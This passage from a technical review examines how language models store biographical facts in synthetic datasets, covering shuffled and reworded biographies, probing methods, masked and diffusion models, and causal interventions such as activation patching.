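| Birth month | 8.3% | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Birth city | 2.5% | 18.8% | 19.2% |

Compared with bioS single, one shuffle raises accuracy for the birth city by 13 percentage points but lowers it for the birth month by 74. In both versions, the model recalls about one attribute per person at the first position. In bioS single this is always the birth date, and after one shuffle it is whichever attribute comes first. QA accuracy falls from 9.7% to 4.4%.

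So the model links stored attributes to a person's name only if that person's attributes appear in more than one order, or if the model gets some other help. Varying the order from person to person isn't enough.

### Several orders for one person

A similar calculation applies to people with several shuffled entries. Suppose a model can recall an attribute from the name only if that attribute came first in at least one of the person's entries. With P entries, this is true for

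1 − (5/6)^P

of people, which is 30.6% for two entries and 59.8% for five. Adding guesses for everyone else, we would expect 32.3% and 60.8% for the birth city. Allen-Zhu and Li tested two and five shuffles of the same six sentences, without rewording them. For most attributes, the probe did better than this calculation predicts.

The difference is much larger when the shuffled entries are also reworded. Two such entries per person were enough for over 90% accuracy, even though for about 69% of people neither entry puts the birth city first. So for most people, the model could recall a birth city it had never read directly after the name.

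One possible reason is that chaining now requires the model to learn more associations. If Anya's employer follows her university in one entry and her birth date in another, a model that chains has to learn to recall the employer from both. Her name comes before the employer in both entries, so the model can instead learn a single association between the name and the employer.

We can work out how often the name is the only constant cue of this kind. Suppose i of the other five attributes come before the employer in one entry, and j of them in the other. The chance that no attribute is in both groups is

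C(5 − i, j) / C(5, j)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If we average over all 36 combinations of i and j, the result is 41%. With five entries, the corresponding figure is 88%. Even when an attribute does come before the employer every time, it may be a poor substitute for the name, since about 1,000 people share each major and about 500 share each birth city.

This still doesn't force the model to use the name, because a network with enough capacity could memorize several chains for each person. But a model that relies on chains has to learn more of them as the data include more orders, while the name-linked solution stays the same size.

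### Help from other people's biographies

Neither reason applies to someone with only one entry. That person's attributes always appear in the same order, so a single chain is enough. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can learn to link such a person's attributes to the name if it also trains on varied biographies of other people.

The researchers added 100,000 new people with different full names and called them celebrities, because famous people also have many biographies online. In bioS, each celebrity had five reworded and shuffled entries. The original 100,000 people, called the minority group, kept one entry each, shuffled once. After pretraining the model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the minority group.

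QA accuracy for the minority group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their biographies had not changed. In bioR, where celebrities had five Llama-written biographies and everyone else had one, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. When both groups' bioR biographies repeated the full name, accuracy reached 82.2%.

The minority group's facts became much easier to extract even though its entries make up only a sixth of the combined data. If pretraining still lasted 80,000 steps, the model trained on each entry about 90 times instead of 540.

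A better grasp of the question format might explain some of this. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared fine-tuning on well-known and obscure facts, using Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts made a model's later answers less accurate, even when it had seen all the facts in pretraining. They also proved in a theoretical model that such training can lead a network to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it has encoded the right one. By this account, questions about celebrities are better fine-tuning material because the model has stored those people's attributes well and can learn that the name determines the answer.

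Two results from Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the change happens mostly in pretraining. First, they also fine-tuned on questions about half of the minority group and tested on the other half, and found negligible differences. Second, even before the model had trained on any questions, including celebrities in the pretraining data often let P-probing recover a minority person's attributes from earlier positions, and it also improved Q-probing from the name alone. The celebrities' biographies therefore affected how the model stored facts about other people.

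### A shared lookup procedure

The most likely explanation is that models recall facts about different people partly through the same mechanism. In the lookup mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues summarize, only the association between a name and its attributes is specific to one person, and the model can use the rest for anyone.

The celebrities' varied entries strongly push the model to develop this mechanism. Once it exists, the model can learn that Anya works at Meta by adding one association to it, even if her own biography always has the same wording and order. The model could also learn a chain, but that may no longer be the quickest way to reduce the loss. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' observation that attention to names develops before knowledge of individuals.

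If this is right, the celebrities' biographies should help the minority group more when the two groups' biographies look alike, because the model has to apply the same procedure to both. Allen-Zhu and Li tested two mismatches. In one, the minority group's sentences kept the fixed order of bioS single while the celebrities' were in random order. In the other, the minority group's entries repeated the full name and the celebrities' entries didn't. QA accuracy for the minority group improved in both cases, but by less than when the formats matched.

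A model can detect these mismatches early in the text. All 100,000 fixed-order entries give the birth date and then the birth city, but only about one in 30 of the celebrities' 500,000 shuffled entries begins that way. About 86% of the entries with this opening therefore belong to the minority group. The model could learn to chain in these entries and use the name in the rest. When everyone's sentences are shuffled, the order gives no such signal.

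General text helped less than the celebrity biographies did. In another bioR experiment, half of the training sequences came from WikiBook, a 16-gigabyte collection of English Wikipedia articles and books. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, this improved the model's English, but the model still had trouble answering questions about the people in bioR. The benefit of the celebrity biographies seems to come from practice at recalling facts about people from similar text, not from exposure to varied language in general.

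WikiBook is an imperfect control because it replaced half of the training text, while the celebrities' biographies replaced about five-sixths. If both runs were equally long, the model trained on the minority group's entries more often in the WikiBook run. Some of the celebrities' effect could come from reducing that repetition. The experiments with mismatched formats kept the proportions of the two groups about the same, so they avoid this problem, and they still show that format matters.

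None of this directly shows that the model uses the same internal components for both groups. A more direct test would be to disable the attention heads that retrieve celebrities' attributes and check whether recall for the minority group also fails.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the same effect occurs in models trained on real text. This would help explain how a chatbot can answer questions about someone who appears in only a few documents, provided those documents resemble the many about better-known people. The bioR results partly support this, since bioR's prose is less uniform than the templates. But one Llama model wrote the biographies of both groups from the same kinds of prompt, so their formats match much more closely than those of web documents usually would.

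### Does paraphrasing help models learn facts?

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important but rare documents with a tool such as ChatGPT before pretraining, because fine-tuning may come too late to correct how a model has stored them. Later work is less favorable to paraphrasing, the kind of rewriting closest to multiplicity.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining the language model OLMo from its publicly available intermediate checkpoints and added passages about fictional entities to the training data. They inserted each passage ten times, at intervals of 100 steps. In one condition they repeated the passage verbatim, and in another they used a new paraphrase each time.

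The researchers measured learning by giving the model the beginning of a sentence and recording the log probability of the correct completion. Some sentences came directly from the passage, others paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several of its statements. Repeating the passage verbatim during training raised the log probability more than training on paraphrases did for all three kinds of sentence. The models also forgot faster after verbatim repetition, and by step 2,000 the log probabilities in the two conditions were similar.

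Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite Chang and colleagues as reporting that paraphrasing degrades factual learning. That is true of the immediate gains, but less true of what the models retained. Chang and colleagues also found a benefit: after training on paraphrases, the models did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones, which fits the biography experiments.

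Lee and colleagues propose that batch size, the number of text sequences used in each model update, explains the disagreement. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each original document with cycling through the original and nine paraphrases of it, and filled the rest of every batch with general text. In a test on six documents, they also varied batch size and model size.

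In small batches, performance on questions that required inference improved for about 20 exposures to the originals, then dropped sharply. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40. Paraphrasing also improved factual recall in models with at least 7 billion parameters, though it was slightly harmful at 1 billion. Larger batches reduced these advantages. At a batch size of 256, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models recalled facts better after training on the originals alone.

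At a batch size of 1,024, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly when trained with paraphrases and 37.2% when trained without them. Its log probabilities for factual completions were slightly worse with paraphrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that a large batch already contains enough general text to prevent overfitting, which makes paraphrasing redundant.

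They then place the earlier studies at opposite ends of this range. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and found a large benefit, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and found none. The pattern fits, but the experiments differ in many other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained only biographies in the main experiments, so larger batches wouldn't have diluted the biographies with general text. Their models also started from random parameters, and each bioS single biography recurred about every 150 steps until the end of training. Chang and colleagues inserted each passage only ten times and then let the model forget.

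Lee and colleagues credit paraphrasing with raising accuracy on biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, but the entries behind that result were shuffled as well as reworded. Rewording alone raised QA accuracy to 41%. Their experiments also suggest that other kinds of variety help more than new wording. When they added blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same documents while keeping the total amount of relevant text constant, accuracy at a batch size of 1,024 rose from 37.5% to 40.3%.

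The biggest difference is in what the experiments measured. Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested recall, but neither group tested which part of the input the model needs to retrieve a fact. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model has to complete a sentence about political reform on Mars, and the prompt includes a description of the planet's former system of government taken from the training passage. A model with chained storage could do well on this because the sentence supplies the cues it needs. Lee and colleagues' factual tests name the document and rephrase the statement, but they also include much of the original sentence's content.

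The bioS single model was already capable of this kind of recall, since it recited the biographies almost perfectly. The finding that paraphrases add little to recall in large batches is therefore compatible with the finding that varied biographies make attributes available from the name. Lee and colleagues examined the networks' weights and found that paraphrasing changed the feed-forward layers more than repeating the originals did, but the size of that change doesn't show whether a name alone is enough to retrieve a fact.

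## Attributes predicted from other attributes

Shuffling all six sentences removes any fixed order from a person's biographies. Ordinary prose is probably more regular, since a profile may mention someone's job before or after their education but will usually name the employer before its location. Allen-Zhu and Li built an intermediate dataset, bioS couple, to test whether a model links an attribute to the one that always precedes it.

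### Three pairs in random order

In bioS couple, the six sentences in each entry form three pairs: birth date and birth city, university and major, company and company city. A program shuffles the pairs but keeps the order within each, which allows six arrangements. One of Anya Briar Forger's entries might begin with MIT and Communications, go on to Meta and Menlo Park, and end with her birth date and birth city (Princeton). Her full name appears only in the opening sentence. The dataset comes in three versions, with one, two or five entries per person.

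Allen-Zhu and Li ran P-probing on models trained on this data, then sorted the results by which of the other five attributes had already appeared. Each of the five can be present or absent, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible subsets for each of the six targets. Most never occur, because the pairs stay together. For example, only 12 of the 32 can occur before Anya's birth city appears.

The probe predicted the birth city much more accurately once the birth date had appeared. It also predicted the major much more accurately after the university, and the company city after the company. Adding entries reduced this dependence, but some remained even with five entries per person.

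The fixed order within pairs can explain why some dependence remains. Suppose Anya has M entries. The chance that neither of the other two pairs comes before her university every time is

1 − 2 × (1/2)^M + (1/3)^M

This gives 33% for one entry, 61% for two and 94% for five. With five entries, her name is usually the only consistent cue to her university, apart from any repeated wording. But her university comes before her major in every entry, so the model can keep using it as a cue to her major, and more entries won't make that cue less reliable.

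About 333 people share each university and their majors are random, so a model that used only the university would get fewer than 3% of majors right. To do better, it has to combine the university with the name or other text.

The jump in accuracy could also occur if the model recalled Princeton from Anya's name alone, but only when a phrase such as "She comes from" signaled a birthplace. The birth city always comes in the sentence after the birth date, so the only probing position between them is the token just before the city. The model has to predict the city there, whatever cues it uses.

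P-probing doesn't produce such a jump automatically, since there was none in the data with five fully shuffled entries per person. But in that data any attribute can come right after the name, while in bioS couple the birth city never does, so recalling the city early is less useful for prediction. One could test whether the model uses the birth date to find the city by replacing the date in Anya's biography with someone else's. If it does, the predicted city should change.

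### The company and its city

Only the last of the three pairs has a real dependency, because the company determines its city. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why company city has the weakest QA accuracy in the bioS datasets. They argue that the model links the city to the company instead of the person, especially if the company comes first.

The QA accuracies in their companion paper make it possible to separate the effect of this dependency from that of a fixed order.

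| Training text | Major | Company | Company city |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, fixed order (bioS single) | 1.0% | 0.4% | 13.7% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order | 43.5% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order, full name in every sentence | 96.1% | 91.9% | 26.8% |
| Five reworded entries, each shuffled | 97.7% | 95.1% | 98.7% |

The 13.7% for company city in bioS single is only the score for always answering New York.

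In the third row, the university comes before the major in every entry, yet the model answers 96.1% of questions about majors correctly. A fixed order therefore doesn't prevent extraction when the name is in the same sentence as the attribute. Company city is also in the same sentence as the name, but its accuracy is only 26.8%. In the last row, the company still determines its city but doesn't always come before it, and accuracy is 98.7%. So accuracy on company city is low when the city both depends on the company and always follows it, and either condition alone lowers accuracy much less.

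This is probably because the link from company to city is easy to learn. There are only 263 such links, and with five entries per person, each one recurs in about 1,900 entries. Once "Meta Platforms" is in the text, the model can predict "Menlo Park" almost perfectly, so linking the city to Anya would reduce the training error very little. The university doesn't provide a similar shortcut to the major, which the model would still need to learn separately for each person. Shuffling removes the shortcut by putting the city before the company in about half of the entries. With five entries per person, the company comes before the city every time for only one person in 32.

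A model trained on the fixed-order data with full names usually answers "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?" incorrectly, even though the question clearly asks about a workplace. This also counts against the idea that the model recalls the city from the name but only when the text indicates a workplace.

P-probing of the same model shows a similar gap. At the first position, where the probe could nearly always predict the company, it predicted the first token of the company city with only 58.8% accuracy. After the company appeared in the text, accuracy for the city rose to 99.9%. The 58.8% is higher than the QA accuracy partly because a first token is easier to predict than a full answer. The probe may also be inferring some cities itself from information about the company.

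In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned models to give both facts in one answer. According to their slides on that work, accuracy was 98% when the question asked for the company and then the city, but 5% in the opposite order. The model can evidently retrieve Anya's employer from her name, and Menlo Park from the employer, but it has trouble doing both before writing the first word of its answer. Once it has written "Meta Platforms", it can easily give the city. Company city is therefore a poor guide to how models store independent facts.

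### Words that predict each other

A fixed order matters for a left-to-right model because it can use only earlier text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses the text on both sides of a word. During training, it learns to restore words hidden from the text, a task called masked language modeling. It can therefore use either the company or the city to predict the other, regardless of which comes first.

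To test whether this solves the extraction problem, Allen-Zhu and Li built GBERT, a version of their GPT-2 model in which every position can receive information from every other. In pretraining, each word had a 15% chance of being chosen for GBERT to predict. They replaced 80% of the chosen words with a mask and 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. GBERT trained on the bioS data for 150,000 steps, nearly twice as many as the left-to-right model.

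Each question had masks after the question mark, one for each token of the answer, and GBERT had to fill in all of them correctly. GBERT could tell the length of the answer from the number of masks, which gave it an advantage over the left-to-right model.

GBERT still answered questions well only about birth date and major, and poorly about the other four attributes. Q-probing accuracy, measured by giving the model only the person's name, again closely tracked QA accuracy, so this relationship doesn't depend on left-to-right prediction.

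Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by how strongly the words within an attribute predict each other. If a person was born in Bellevue, WA, a model can predict "WA" from "Bellevue" without any information about the person, and "WA" narrows 200 possible cities to a few. When GBERT has to predict one of these words in pretraining, the other is visible about 86% of the time, so it can learn the association between them without linking the full answer to the name. That association doesn't help with a question, where both words are missing. Many majors are single words, so GBERT has no other part of the answer to predict them from.

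Birth dates help test this explanation. GBERT does well on them, probably because the month, day and year are independent, so a visible month reveals little about a missing year. If GBERT failed at longer answers because pretraining rarely removes all the words of one attribute at once, dates should be harder than cities. With a 15% chance for each word, the program selects both "Bellevue" and "WA" in 2.25% of cases, but all three parts of a date in only 0.3%.

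The independence of the words only partly explains why GBERT links dates and majors to the name. The other attributes are usually visible too, so GBERT could have learned to predict Anya's major from them, much as the left-to-right model seems to do on bioS single. Its success with majors suggests that it relies less on the other attributes than that model does.

If associations between neighboring words cause the failures, masking those words together should help. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) found evidence for this with a different setup. They trained a model further on several masking tasks and then tested it on factual questions. The model retained more facts when they masked whole entities, or groups of words that tend to occur together, than when they masked random tokens.

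The 15% masking rate may also matter. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that 40% worked better for models the size of BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models. They tested the models on language-understanding and reading-comprehension benchmarks, so their result doesn't show that a higher rate would improve recall of biographies. But a higher rate would hide "WA" more often when the model has to predict "Bellevue".

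### Diffusion language models

The 2023 GBERT experiment used a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Researchers have since developed much larger models that also learn by restoring hidden words. A masked diffusion model starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in over several steps. It learns to do this by training on texts with anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them hidden. Kitouni and colleagues point out that training at a single fixed masking rate, as with GBERT, doesn't produce a good text generator.

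The varying rate could weaken the shortcut between "Bellevue" and "WA". If every masking rate t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that training hides k particular words at once is

∫₀¹ t^k dt = 1/(k + 1)

The chance that every word of a two-word attribute is masked is a third, compared with 2.25% for GBERT. For a five-word university name, it is a sixth, compared with less than 0.01%. The model would therefore often have to predict a whole attribute from the rest of the text. That doesn't guarantee that it stores the attribute with the person's name, because it could predict the attribute from others in the text.

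*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) offers some indirect evidence by comparing the two kinds of model when training repeats a limited amount of text many times. A fitted constant for how long repetition remains useful was about 500 passes through the data for diffusion models and 15 for left-to-right models. The paper attributes part of this advantage to random masking, which makes the model predict the same tokens in many orders, somewhat like rewriting the data. The left-to-right model made around 540 passes through bioS single, so a diffusion model might gain more from the same repetition. But the comparison concerns how well models learn language in general, not whether they can recall a fact from a name.

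More direct work on facts concerns the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer when given B and asked for A. Kitouni and colleagues found that left-to-right models failed in this way when asked for the name that went with a birth date. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that masked diffusion models have the problem much less. They argue that random masking, the usual explanation, is insufficient because it trains the model to fill the blank in "___ is B", while the reversed question requires it to fill the blank in "B is ___".

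Their analysis of a one-layer model traces the transfer to shared parameters. The same weights store the association between A and B whichever comes first, and the relative position of the two tokens affects only which positions receive attention, not what is retrieved from them. Experiments with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, matched the theory's predictions.

If the theory also holds for longer texts, diffusion models should be less sensitive than left-to-right models to the order of facts in a biography. But the theory is about pairs of items, and in a biography the name is only one of many cues a model can use to predict a fact. A diffusion model could store the link between Meta and Menlo Park in both directions and still fail to link either to Anya. Running Q-probing on a diffusion model trained on bioS couple would test this.

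## Whether a successful probe shows where knowledge is stored

If a model has trained on heavily rewritten biographies, a probe can read Anya Briar Forger's employer from a hidden state just after her name. One might draw three conclusions from this:

- The hidden state contains enough information for a classifier to predict that Anya works at Meta.
- The model relies on that information when it later writes "Meta Platforms".
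- The weights that link Anya to Meta act at the position where the probe reads.

A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To show that the model relies on it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. To show where the model links the name to the fact, they also have to identify which weights produce the information, and at which token position. Allen-Zhu and Li did neither, although they describe attributes as stored on names.

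Because P-probing reads the last layer, it can find a fact in a vector that the model doesn't use to state that fact later. In a transformer, attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, so later positions can't read the output of the last layer. That output affects only the prediction of the next token. Suppose P-probing finds Anya's employer in the last layer at "was born on". The model uses that vector only to predict "October", so removing the employer from it couldn't stop the model from writing "Meta Platforms" four sentences later. The model may well use the same information in a lower layer, where later positions can read it, but P-probing doesn't test lower layers.

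### Other sources for the answer

A probe has its own parameters, so it might learn the answers instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this risk by replacing the real answers with random ones and checking how well a probe can learn them. The answers in bioS are already random, and Allen-Zhu and Li tested each probe on people left out of its training, so memorizing answers couldn't raise its accuracy.

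Comparing models is an even better control. Allen-Zhu and Li used the same probe design to predict the same facts from every bioS model. At the first position, P-probing predicted the company with about 2% accuracy for the model pretrained on bioS single and 99.9% for the model pretrained on five reworded and shuffled entries per person. A probe that had learned the answers on its own would have done equally well on both models, so the difference must come from pretraining.

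The information a probe finds may also come from the names themselves. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examined claims, based on linear probes, that language models represent properties of the world, such as where a city is or when a historical figure died. Barenholtz repeated the analyses with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The only computation on the input was averaging the vectors of the words in a name.

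The averaged vectors explained 50–59% of the variance in latitude and longitude for nearly 40,000 places, and 42–57% of the variance in historical figures' year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached 87% for places and 78% for death years, but much of what they recovered was evidently available without a language model. Ordinary word associations can account for this. For example, the names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

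This would be a serious objection to a probe that predicted the birthplaces of real people, since a surname often suggests a country. In bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li drew names and attributes independently, so "Forger" suggests no employer in particular. A small statistical trace remains, because Anya's biography links each of her three names to Meta. Suppose a model recorded only which employers occur with "Anya", which with "Briar" and which with "Forger". Given the sizes of the name pools, about 32 of the 263 companies would appear on all three lists, and a random choice among them would be right about 3% of the time. Using how often each employer occurs with each name would help somewhat, but accuracy would remain far below 99.9%.

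Barenholtz also tested static vectors for whole entities, trained on Wikipedia with one vector per article. These explained 79% of the variance in coordinates and 80% in year of death, and the second figure is close to Llama-2-7B's. He concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations in text. That distinction matters a great deal for real places but much less for Anya, because the fact that she works at Meta is only an association between her full name and a company. The probes need to show that her full name is enough to retrieve it.

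### What the rank checks settle

The probes are only nearly linear because they include a trainable update to the embedding layer. This update changes the input to 12 frozen nonlinear layers, and so changes what those layers compute.

The update can't supply the employers of people in the test half, but it could prompt the frozen layers to retrieve facts that they wouldn't retrieve in ordinary text. A successful Q-probe therefore shows that the pretrained layers can get from Anya's name to Meta given a suitable prompt, but not that they do so whenever her name appears. P-probing is closer to passive observation because it uses real biographies and a much smaller update.

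Allen-Zhu and Li compared updates of different ranks and found the smaller ones sufficient. If the probes' accuracy came mostly from the update, a larger update should have produced clearly higher accuracy, especially on models where the probes fail. The checks don't include a rank of zero, so they don't show how much of the information would be readable without any update.

A linear readout at the last layer shows that the information has a simple format there. The frozen layers below may have combined several positions and applied many nonlinear steps to produce it. The evidence therefore doesn't support Allen-Zhu and Li's broader inference that, at the last layer, the model extracts facts about a person without complex transformations or information from several positions.

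### When the last layer omits a fact

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. When P-probing does not recover the employer at the first position in bioS single, a middle layer may still contain it, because P-probing reads the last layer, which is used at that position to predict a month.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied why models represent information that doesn't help with the next token. They divide the training signal for a hidden state into three parts:

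- *Direct learning* comes from errors in predicting the next token.
- *Pre-caching* comes from errors at later tokens, when attention at those positions draws on this hidden state.
- *Circuit sharing* comes from errors whose path back to the weights bypasses this hidden state. These errors still affect it, because the transformer applies the same weights at every position.

Direct learning does not train the model to represent Anya's employer at "was born on". Pre-caching can, but only in the lower layers, because the position before "Meta Platforms" can use their output, while no later position reads the output of the last layer. If the employer appears in the last layer, it must be there because of circuit sharing or because it was left over from the layers below. The last layer is therefore where we have the least reason to expect it.

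Rofin and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained linear probes to read the state of each square. In every layer, the probes did worse on squares that didn't affect the next legal moves than on squares that did, and the gap grew with depth. The probes still did better than chance on the irrelevant squares, because pre-caching and circuit sharing had both contributed to representing them. The experiment didn't involve recalling facts, but it suggests that probing only the last layer can underestimate what a model has retrieved.

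One bioS result shows that the last layer doesn't always discard such facts. When reworded entries kept a fixed order but repeated the full name in every sentence, P-probing could nearly always predict the employer at the first position, although the employer never came next there. Circuit sharing would explain this, because the name also opened the sentence about the employer. So probing the last layer where the employer doesn't come next isn't enough to explain the low accuracy on bioS single. But in bioS single, Anya's name never appears right before her employer, so training may have done less to make the last layers keep the employer available.

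Allen-Zhu and Li partly address this objection by adding low-rank updates to the query and value matrices of the frozen model. The query matrices help determine which positions attention reads, and the value matrices determine what it takes from them. If a middle layer already contained the employer, a small change to later attention might have carried it to the last layer. They report that P-probing accuracy didn't rise significantly, but omit the details, including the size of the updates and the accuracies. This is useful evidence against the objection, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Probing every layer would be a more direct test.

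The objection applies less to Q-probing because the model does not have to predict a birth date at the ending token. Q-probing's low accuracy on bioS single therefore makes it less likely that information about the employer is present but undetected. But Q-probing also reads only the last layer.

The information also doesn't have to be in a single vector. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can reproduce a whole name from the hidden state at the name's last token. They inserted that vector and a trained prompt vector into the model's input and let the model generate text. The best of their Pythia and Phi models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% for arbitrary three-token sequences. Middle layers gave the best results.

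When the original sentence was also available, the best result rose to 93%. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token doesn't generally contain the whole name, because the model can use attention to retrieve the rest. Similarly, the hidden state at "Forger" could lack part of the name, with "Anya" and "Briar" contributing only at a later position. A probe at "Forger" might then miss an employer that the model could retrieve from the full name one token later. This is a reason to probe after the name, as Q-probing does. But the experiment tested for names rather than attributes, so it doesn't show whether the same vectors contain facts about the people.

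### Looking up a fact at the name

Zucchet and colleagues summarize a lookup mechanism that describes more specifically what happens at the name. For Anya, feed-forward layers at "Forger" would retrieve facts about her, and late attention layers at "She had a job at" would select her employer.

They trace the feed-forward part of this account to work that includes Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For fact retrieval at the name and late selection, they cite Geva and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), among others. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li as evidence that facts appear at the last token of the name. That overstates the probing result, because the Q-probe reads the token after the name.

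If this account is correct, retrieval at "Forger" is a case of pre-caching in the sense of Rofin and colleagues. The next token after "Forger" begins a phrase such as "was born on", so knowing her employer doesn't help the model predict it. Training encourages the model to retrieve the employer there because doing so helps it predict "Meta" at a later token. This incentive acts on the layers below the last, and P-probing and Q-probing don't read those layers.

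Zucchet and colleagues tested part of this account on models they had trained on biographies. Their main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Early in training, it learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The researchers suspected that the model was learning where to direct its attention during this plateau.

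To find out, they designed an experiment called attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies at various stages. Then they trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of one saved copy. An attention pattern specifies how strongly each position draws on every other position, but not the content that attention moves, so the new model still had to learn the facts in its other weights.

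Patterns from later in the reference model's plateau helped the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after that plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from around steps 500 to 1,000 were worse than those from before any learning. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to words indicating the type of attribute, and less to the name. Its attention to the name then increased during the plateau.

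This is causal evidence that suitable attention patterns make facts about individuals easier to learn, but it doesn't show where the finished model retrieves Anya's employer. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that the patching experiment alone doesn't identify the specific mechanism they propose, and they rely on the model's growing attention to names for additional support.

### Changing the activity of trained models

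Other researchers have intervened in models after training. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that represent well-known people, places and other entities. The experiments in *Where Knowledge Collides* changed how a model chose between two contradictory facts about an invented person. The table compares these interventions with attention patching.

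| Study | Models | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | An eight-layer transformer trained only on biographies | Attention patterns during training |
| Yona and colleagues | Seven models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo models | Single feed-forward neurons |
| *Where Knowledge Collides* | GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, with further training on biographies | Attention outputs at the last token of the prompt |

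Yona and colleagues gave each model varied prompts about 200 popular entities and recorded neuron activity at the last token of the name. For each entity, they selected the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the selected neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

They then multiplied the selected neuron's activity by a negative number. For Barack Obama, this reduced their measure of recall from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed their test for an entity-specific effect. This shows that the model uses these neurons to recall facts. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the token position where this happens, because the intervention applied to every token. However, the researchers think that most of the effect came from tokens where the neuron would normally be active.

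In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the hidden state at that one position to an average over many entities. Then they activated the neuron for the missing entity. For 63.3% of the 109 questions where the model had succeeded with the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens. When they activated the neuron for a different entity, this happened for only 1.8% of the questions. The 63.3% figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity.

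These results support the idea that early feed-forward layers at the name help determine which facts the model can recall. The neuron seems to identify the entity, and later parts of the network must still supply the spouse or birthplace. The causal evidence was clear only in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other models. Some neurons may also respond to the last word of a name. The same neuron ranked highest for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another ranked highest for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Such a neuron would help little in recalling Anya's employer, since about 100 people in bioS have the last name Forger.

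*Where Knowledge Collides* provides evidence about the later step, when the model produces its answer. Its models were trained on two biographies that listed different universities or employers for the same person. The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They gave a model a prompt about that person and replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with the output from a prompt about someone else, for whom the model gave the competing answer.

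Patching the most influential layer changed the answer to the competing one in 72.6% of cases in Llama-3.2-1B, around 65% in OPT-2.7B and 63% in Qwen3-4B, but only 23.5% in GPT-2 XL. That layer was always among the last few. This fits the idea that late attention brings the chosen fact to the position where the model writes it. The patching result doesn't show where the model retrieved the fact, because the patch supplies the fact just before the answer. The study also left the feed-forward layers largely unexamined.

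None of these three studies tested chained storage. Zucchet and colleagues put the full name in every sentence and shuffled the sentences, which encourages a model to rely on the name. Yona and colleagues used famous entities, which the training data probably described in many ways. *Where Knowledge Collides* prompted for a fact directly, without the sentences that came before it in the biography.

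A test on the bioS single model could begin by changing only the name. The model would read Anya's biography up to "She had a job at", with her name replaced by that of Carlos Jameson Stokes, who works for United Airlines in the data. If the model still writes "Meta Platforms", it's relying on the rest of her biography, and if it switches to "United Airlines", it's relying on the name. An unrelated answer would suggest that it needs both.

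Activation patching could then locate the source more precisely. Researchers could restore Anya's name and replace the hidden states at her birth date, university or major with those from Stokes's biography, one position and layer at a time. In a chained model, some of these replacements should change the employer the model predicts. The layers where this happens would show where the model uses those earlier attributes.

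## What the storage pattern predicts about answering questions

If chained storage is what stops a model from answering questions about Anya Briar Forger, then training text that links her attributes to her name should also make the questions answerable. Fine-tuning tests this without looking inside the network. These are Allen-Zhu and Li's average accuracies over the six attributes, for people whose questions they left out of fine-tuning:

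| Pretraining text | QA accuracy |
|---|---|
| One entry, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One entry, fixed order (bioS single) | 9.7% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five reworded entries, each shuffled | 96.6% |

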